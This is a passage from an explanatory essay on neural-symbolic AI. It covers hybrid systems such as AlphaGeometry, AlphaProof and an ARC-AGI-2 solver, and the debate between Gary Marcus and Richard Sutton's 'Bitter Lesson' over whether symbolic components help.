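Later models did much better but were still not fully reliable. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini translate each geometry problem five times and then combine its attempts. It got 33 of 44 right, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones. Translation is easiest when the vocabulary is small. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, used a network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao told *Scientific American* that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needed a tenth as many and reached 92% accuracy with 1% as many.

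Errors also matter less when somebody reads the translation, as mathematicians do with the statement of a theorem. When an assistant turns a customer's question into a database query, usually nobody reads the query.

### A symbolic solver next to a neural one

Some systems run both a neural network and a logic engine and combine their answers. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tried this on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance.

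Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, mutating and selecting candidates. Pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, a neural solver that had won the previous year's contest with a score of about 24%. Together, the two solvers scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

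They conclude that neural and symbolic methods together are better than either alone. The gain is real, but it need not come from the symbolic method, because two solvers that make different mistakes usually do better together, whatever their design. Chervonyi and colleagues found a similar gain with two purely neural models that suggested slightly different points for the same geometry problems. The contest also restricts computing power, so its scores do not show what the largest language models can do.

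### The dispute over what these systems prove

Marcus, who had long argued for operations over variables, sees the successful hybrids as vindication. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he lists AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and language models that run code among his examples. He gives most weight to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He compares a hand-written component in its leaked source code, with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, to classical symbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue more generally that scaling up networks is not enough.

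Many researchers on the other side cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that search and learning, general methods that can use ever more computing power, keep outperforming attempts to build human knowledge into AI systems. In the *Scientific American* article he said the lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". On this view, a model that runs Python or Lean is a general learner using a tool, much as a person uses a calculator.

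The two sides rely on facts that don't conflict. Marcus can point to AlphaGeometry, where the engine solved 14 problems alone and GPT-4 solved none, and to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is too long for ordinary human checking. He also cites an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a hybrid planner used almost a hundred times less energy than a neural system, but he concedes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that its designers built the planner for that one purpose. The scaling side can point to the 2025 gold medals and to Chervonyi and colleagues' finding that a model trained on geometry in ordinary English did as well as one trained in the specialised language.

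Claude Code is the weakest of Marcus's examples. Nearly all software has branches, and counting them doesn't show how much of the reasoning they do. He also doesn't compare Claude Code with the same model running without them, the kind of test that makes the AlphaGeometry result persuasive.

Part of the disagreement is over which systems count as neural-symbolic. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (2026), include a system only if it uses explicit symbolic structures directly in learning or inference. A model that calls a tool qualifies if it produces something formal, such as a program or a query, that another program executes or checks. By this test, AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and the Fermat agents are neural-symbolic, but the 2025 gold-medal models and models that only look up web pages are not.

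The question of what to build matters more, and Sutton's lesson separates the examples better than the neural-symbolic label does. Sutton warned against hand-writing knowledge of how to solve problems, and AlphaGeometry's geometric rules are such knowledge. They gave the system a large lead in 2024 but also limited it, and a general model passed the medal standard the next year without them. AlphaProof fits the lesson much better, since it learned mainly from its own attempts and relied on search. Lean's kernel contains the rules of logic but no advice about which step to try, although AlphaProof also used Lean's library of human-written theorems and tactics.

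AlphaProof also poses a problem for a stronger objection from the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who has called neural-symbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. The objection is serious for systems that have to pass gradients through logic, but AlphaProof could be trained using only Lean's check of each attempt.

When Luong and Lockhart announced Google DeepMind's gold medal, they wrote that the company was still working on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and that they expected the most useful agents to combine fluent language with formally verified reasoning.
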